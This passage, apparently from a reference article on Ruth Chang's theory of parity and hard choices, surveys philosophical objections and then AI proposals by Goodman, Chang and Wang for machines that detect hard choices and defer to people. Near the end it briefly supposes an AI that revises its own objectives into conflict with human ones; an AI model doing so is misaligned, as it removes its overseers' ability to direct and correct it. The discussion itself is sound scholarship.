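Parity is symmetric, irreflexive and nontransitive, but so is incomparability, so these properties don't show that options on a par can be compared. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, count Chang as a proponent of incomparability in their technical sense, while noting that she calls the same pairs comparable. According to *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments*, two options may still be comparable as both positive or both negative, even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Raz could say that two good careers are comparable in this weaker sense.

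The dispute is about more than words if Chang is right that a choice between options on a par falls within the scope of reason while a choice between incomparable options does not. If Raz is right that reason permits either of two incomparable options, much of the difference between parity and incomparability disappears.

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Joshua Gert have proposed related models of parity based on which preferences are permissible. On Rabinowicz's model, one option is better than another if you are required to prefer it, and two options are equally good if you are required to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if you may prefer either.

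In the earlier example of the two jobs, the artist's job scores higher than the banking job with the raise if money has a weight of 0.4, and lower if the weight is 0.6. If both weights are permissible, you may prefer either job. You must still prefer the banking job with the raise to the same job without it, because the raise helps at every weight. All three premises of the small improvement argument are then true, so the pattern is at least coherent. The same numbers illustrated vagueness earlier, but in that case no fact determined which weight was right, while in this one several weights are permissible.

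Chang is sympathetic to these models but notes that they assume we should understand values in terms of fitting attitudes. Dorr and colleagues object that Rabinowicz's model conflicts with the meaning of "better". Suppose it is permissible to prefer the pie to the sorbet or to be indifferent, but not to prefer the sorbet. By Rabinowicz's definitions, the pie is at least as good as the sorbet and the sorbet is not at least as good as the pie, yet the pie is not better. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result.

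### Do comparatives allow a fourth relation?

Dorr and colleagues argue that all comparatives in natural language, from "taller" to "more beautiful", obey trichotomy, as long as the word applies to both things and keeps the same meaning throughout. Part of their evidence is how people reason. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But this would not follow if the two papers could be on a par, since Taylor's could then fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. Chang can reply that people reason this way because they take trichotomy for granted, which she wants them to stop doing.

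Another of their arguments is harder to answer. It assumes that a good career is better than one that is not good. Imagine a series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying ten dollars a year more than the last, starting with one that is not good and ending with a good one. Somewhere in the series, a career that is not good comes just before a good one. If ten dollars makes as little difference here as Chang says it does elsewhere, some legal career should be on a par with both. But if the legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet career that is not good, and if it is not good, it is worse than the good clarinet career. So it cannot be on a par with both.

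Chang could say that no career is on a par with careers on both sides of the line between good and not good. But the same argument applies to the line between good and very good, and to any other line speakers might draw, so options could be on a par only within narrow bands. She could instead deny that the legal career must be either good or not good. Dorr and colleagues assume that it must be, even though "good" is vague, and they accept that a single cent can make the difference.

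They use vagueness to explain why parity is tempting. When people say that neither of two comedians was funnier and that they were not equally funny, they mean that none of these is *definitely* true. Similarly, someone may say that a man is neither bald nor not bald. A drawback of this explanation is that it implies that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, even when no weighting of pay against creativity seems to be the right one. But if Chang accepts that every career is either good or not good, and still holds that careers on opposite sides of that line can be on a par, she has to deny that a good career is always better than one that is not good. That principle is at least as obvious as the premises of the small improvement argument.

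## How should one choose between options on a par, and could a machine do it?

Suppose Chang is right that a career in philosophy and a career in law are on a par for you. You still have to choose one, and weighing them again will give the same result. Chang advises you to commit to one and so create a reason for choosing it.

### Creating a reason

*Hard Choices* sorts reasons by where they come from. A *given reason* has its source outside your will. Law offers financial security, and that counts in its favour whatever you decide. A *will-based reason* exists only because you have willed some feature of an option to be a reason for you. Chang calls the view that people have both kinds *hybrid voluntarism*. In the choice between philosophy and law, it works like this:

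1. You compare the careers on everything that matters and find that your given reasons are on a par.
2. You put yourself behind a feature of one career, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy.
3. You now have a will-based reason to choose philosophy, in addition to the given reason that the same excitement already provided.
4. Taking both kinds of reason together, you may now have most reason to become a philosopher.

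Someone else with the same given reasons could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer, without either person making a mistake.

The "may" in step 4 obscures a difficulty. Chang's small improvement argument implies that a minor advantage, such as the bank's extra 500 dollars a month, need not settle a hard choice. A weak will-based reason need not settle it either, so a commitment has to create a fairly weighty one. *Hard Choices* does not explain where that weight comes from.

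On Chang's account, committing differs from picking at random because it changes your reasons. If you flip a coin and it lands on philosophy, you have the same reasons as before. But your given reasons did not favour committing to philosophy over committing to law either, so a critic could say that Chang has only moved the arbitrary choice to an earlier step. She mentions research suggesting that the brain works differently when people follow external reasons than when they choose by some internal state. This is some evidence that there are two ways of choosing, but not that either one creates reasons.

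A commitment also differs from a promise in that you can make it without anyone else accepting it. Promises give you reasons only because of a general principle that people have reason to do what they promised, and Chang thinks commitments don't depend on such a principle. She argues that committing is an act of willing something to be a reason, not a belief, a desire or a plan. Anyone who does this presupposes that it can work, much as someone who stipulates a word's meaning presupposes that words can get meanings that way. It would then be odd, she argues, for a principle outside the will to give you a reason on condition that you act as if you could create one yourself.

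At most, this shows how commitments change our reasons *if* they change them. Presupposing a power doesn't show that one has it, since people who cast spells also presuppose that spells can work. Chang grants in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that the power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021), she tries to make sense of it through metaphysical grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case. This clarifies her claim but gives a doubter little reason to accept it.

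Wang (2024), in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, offers a less mysterious alternative based on the view that all reasons rest on desires. On this view, someone who resolves a hard choice by deliberating must come to desire one option more than the other. Chang would object that this makes people "slaves" to whatever gives them their reasons. She wants us to be free to determine what we have most reason to do, not just free to choose either option.

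### What does a commitment bind?

*Hard Choices* gives the example of George, who has so far been only a casual fling. You can commit to building a life with him, then have doubts a moment later and drop the commitment. If you married him in the meantime, you may still owe him alimony when you leave, but that obligation is a given reason, which you have because of what you promised.

In *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Schaab (2019) doubts that a commitment like this creates a real reason, because it must be possible to fail to act on a reason. If giving up philosophy also ends your commitment to it, you can never act against the commitment, and it is only a psychological push.

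Schaab's remedy is to treat committing as holding yourself accountable, much as one person holds another accountable. Suppose Arnold is standing on Bella's foot and she demands that he move. He does something wrong if he ignores her, but not if she withdraws the demand. Similarly, you could neglect your commitment to philosophy or release yourself from it. This makes a commitment an obligation to yourself, which is much closer to a promise than Chang wants. It also leaves you free to release yourself whenever you like.

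Chang may not need the remedy. A graduate student who has committed to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and then watches television for a week may still be committed. She may still will that excitement to be a reason for her but fail to act on it. Schaab replies that Chang has no account of how deciding against something differs from ceasing to be committed to it. The television example suggests that the two differ, at least for short lapses, but the difference is much harder to find if the student leaves philosophy for good.

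Chang accepts that a commitment can give you a reason while it lasts but does nothing to keep you from dropping it. She contrasts commitment with what decision theorists call *resolute choice*, which means sticking to an earlier plan and so avoiding a series of trades that leaves you worse off. Commitment doesn't prevent such trades. As in the earlier example, someone could commit to interior design over banking, drop the commitment, and then take the same banking job without its bonus.

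On Chang's view, the will-based reasons that commitments create can only settle what given reasons leave open. If all reasons came from the will, as some followers of Kant hold, people could give themselves reasons to murder. Schaab points out that this limit restricts what people do more than why they do it. Jane, for whom banking and painting are on a par, might commit to the fact that a banker can disappoint poor people who apply for loans. Since her given reasons allow her to become a banker, this nasty reason could settle her choice.

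### Is it all right to drift?

In the talk, which GoTranscript's *Embracing Hard Choices* transcribes in full, Chang says that drifters "allow the world to write the story of their lives" by letting fear, rewards or the ease of an option determine what they do. *Hard Choices* is more lenient, telling people to "commit or drift" and calling both responses rational. Someone who drifts into law because it is safe or will please their parents does not act against their given reasons, since those reasons did not favour philosophy over law.

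The two statements are compatible if drifting is a missed opportunity rather than an error. Chang came close to saying so in February 2026, when she told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that drifting "would be a shame". In August 2024, the podcast Then Do Better had quoted milder advice that if you can't commit, it's okay to drift by dipping a toe into one option and gathering information. This information may show what you are able to commit to, as Chang's years as a lawyer did for her, even if it doesn't show that one option was better all along.

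But if drifting is rational, it is unclear why the choice is hard. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, raises this problem for theories of hard choices in general. If you may take any option that is not worse than another, you could just take one. Chang can answer that you are also deciding who to be. This explains well why people agonise over careers, but is less convincing for haircuts and toaster ovens, which she also counts among possible hard choices.

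### What a single number leaves out

Machine learning usually relies on an *objective function*, a formula that scores a system's performance with a single number. Engineers train the system to make that number as high or as low as possible. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues that no such function can represent parity.

The reason comes from the small improvement argument. A function that ranks neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet higher must give them the same score, so if whipped cream raises the pie's score at all, the pie then ranks above the sorbet.

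Goodman also concludes that systems that learn what people value by watching what they choose, an approach the computer scientist Stuart Russell has championed, can misread those choices. If Alice takes the pie, an observer who assumes trichotomy will infer that she finds it at least as tasty as the sorbet, when she may have found them on a par. And if she created a reason by committing, there was no complete set of preferences to discover before she chose.

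Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and several of the most natural ones generally cannot all be met at once. Goodman concludes that some of these definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one. But the conflict does not show that the definitions are on a par, because one may be fairer than the others, or "fair" may be vague. Goodman also accepts that once people have committed to a definition, engineers can build it into an AI system. The example therefore shows at most that people should choose the objective, not that AI cannot help with hard choices.

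### Should a machine stop and ask?

In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) held that AI must be of limited use to us if we cannot teach machines to internalise human values. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in a 2024 book on AI and morality, she proposes a way to design machines that make choices for us. Some technologists want to ban such machines and allow only tools that inform human decisions. Chang thinks it is too late for that, since algorithms already choose people's news and decide who gets a mortgage. She wants machines to recognise hard choices, then halt and wait for a person to decide.

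Chang's argument depends on the claim that a machine may always flip a coin when it faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never in a hard choice. "May" here refers to *intrinsic* permissibility, which depends on how the options relate and not on, say, whether flipping a coin saves time.

Chang's claim about uncertainty is false as a general rule. Suppose one closed box has a 90 percent chance of containing 100 pounds and another has a 10 percent chance. You don't know which box holds more, but their expected values are 90 and 10 pounds. Flipping a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 50 pounds, which is 40 less than choosing the first box. Chang compares uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, and her claim is plausible if you know nothing about what either contains, but few decisions are like that. An uncertain machine may also have good reason to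 consult a person who knows more, so hard choices aren't the only ones that call for stopping to ask.

The claim about hard choices has its own problem. If you may drift into law because it is the path of least resistance, it is unclear why you may not choose it by flipping a coin. Chang could say that flipping a coin means treating the careers as equally good, which they are not. But somebody can flip a coin just to get the decision over with, and many of Reuter and Messerli's participants were willing to do so.

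Cherwell's interviewer also objected that, even if Chang is right, AI would go wrong only in hard cases and would do fine in the rest. Chang answered by comparing AI to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person or move to a particular city. These choices need not be bad, but a child who always obeys becomes the person the parents had in mind.

This is a better argument for involving people than the one about coins, but it changes what the machine does wrong. If two careers are on a par, a machine that recommends one takes away an opportunity to commit, even though the career it recommends is not worse. It may not do even that, since you can commit to a career that someone else suggested. The worry is more serious when one system advises millions of people and always favours, say, money over creativity. Picking at random would remove that bias,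 though it would not help anyone become the author of their own life. The analogy also fits personal decisions best. When a company chooses between job applicants, the applicants have the most at stake but don't get to commit.

### The Parity Model project

Chang has led an attempt to put these ideas into software, with a grant from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. According to *The Parity Model*, a page by Oxford's Faculty of Law, her team includes the robotics researcher Nick Hawes, who co-leads the grant, and the logician Kit Fine. The project was to last one year and use simplified models.

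In the part of the work about hiring, the system applies an employer's criteria and alerts the hiring committee when it finds a hard choice between candidates. The committee then clarifies what matters most, and its answer shapes how the algorithm behaves in future. This is in tension with Chang's view that commitments do not bind. On her view, a committee that commits to originality over experience on Monday is free to drop that commitment on Tuesday, but applicants could reasonably complain if the standard changed overnight. If the committee is bound by the answer it gave the algorithm, that answer works more like a policy than a commitment.

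The team is also developing a prototype app for personal decisions that runs on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A user describes a choice, and the app classifies it as hard or not, goes through the values at stake, and prompts the user to consider what they could commit to. Classifying the choice may be the most difficult step, because ignorance and parity can produce the same reactions in a user.

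Oxford's Faculty of Law describes the project's aims and methods but gives no results, so its page does not show that the software can tell hard choices from other difficult ones. The faculty also mentions an early-stage project, led by Goodman, on algorithms to help senior military commanders recognise hard choices. Russell, whose approach Goodman had criticised, is taking part in that project.

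### Several scores in place of one

The philosopher Kangyu Wang agrees that AI systems have trouble with hard choices but thinks Chang argues for this badly. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Wang (2025) criticises her for not engaging with any specific technology. A large language model can already tell a user that a choice is hard and explain what each option has in its favour. Wang replies on Chang's behalf that such a model only plays the part of a decision-maker. That reply is less reassuring when the model can act, because an agent that books a flight to Lisbon has settled where its user is going, even if it has not made a real decision.

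Wang also says that Chang merely assumes that machines need to identify hard choices. People have let ordinary software make decisions for decades without requiring this. Wang offers a better reason for machines to identify hard choices. Someone who went to Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and deliberated until they preferred Lisbon. The record of their choice is the same in all three cases, so a system that learns from such records can mistake an arbitrary pick for a sign of what the person values.

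Handing choices back to people also fails when there is little time to decide. A self-driving car constantly trades safety against comfort and progress. Consulting the driver about every hard trade-off would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether to delegate a choice depends on its structure and the values at stake, but this example shows that it also depends on the time available.

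Chang's word "intrinsically" allows for letting the car pick when time is short, since lack of time is an extrinsic reason. People can also decide in advance. Engineers already set the weights that a car gives to its aims, although Wang notes that they tune them for reliable driving and do not claim to have made a defensible ethical judgement. Wang's example of donated livers shows how deciding in advance could work. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing livers between regions, identified the ones that traded off deaths, fairness and distance most efficiently, and left the choice among those to policymakers. Once someone has chosen a rule, a computer can rank the patients for each new liver without a further human decision.

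To identify hard choices, Wang suggests giving a machine several reward models that score the options with slightly different weights. The machine prefers an option only if all the models rank it first. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent, and if they disagree, it flags a hard choice. With the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 from the earlier example of the two jobs, one model would choose the artist's job and the other the banking job, both before and after the raise, so the machine would pass the small improvement test that a machine with a single score fails.

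The proposed machine would hardly ever find different options equally good. When only two things matter, two models that weight them differently can each give a pair of options equal scores only if the options match on both. Somebody also has to decide how far apart the weights may be, and a wider range will produce more flags. Most importantly, the models would disagree in the same way if one set of weights were correct and the engineers did not know which. Wang insists that the weights stand for permissible ways of valuing things and not for uncertainty, but this is the designer's interpretation, which the machine's output could not confirm. Wang has not tested whether the idea is technically feasible.

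A machine that flags a hard choice must still respond to it, whether by asking a person, picking at random, or changing its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang thinks random picking is fine for choosing a holiday but not for more serious choices. Wang also says that no known AI system can revise its objectives as freely as people revise their desires. Building a system that could do so might be unwise, because its new objectives could conflict with ours. On Chang's view, even that machine could not commit on your behalf, because a will-based reason comes from the will of the person who has it. A machine that committed to the intellectual excitement of philosophy would at most give itself a reason to study philosophy.
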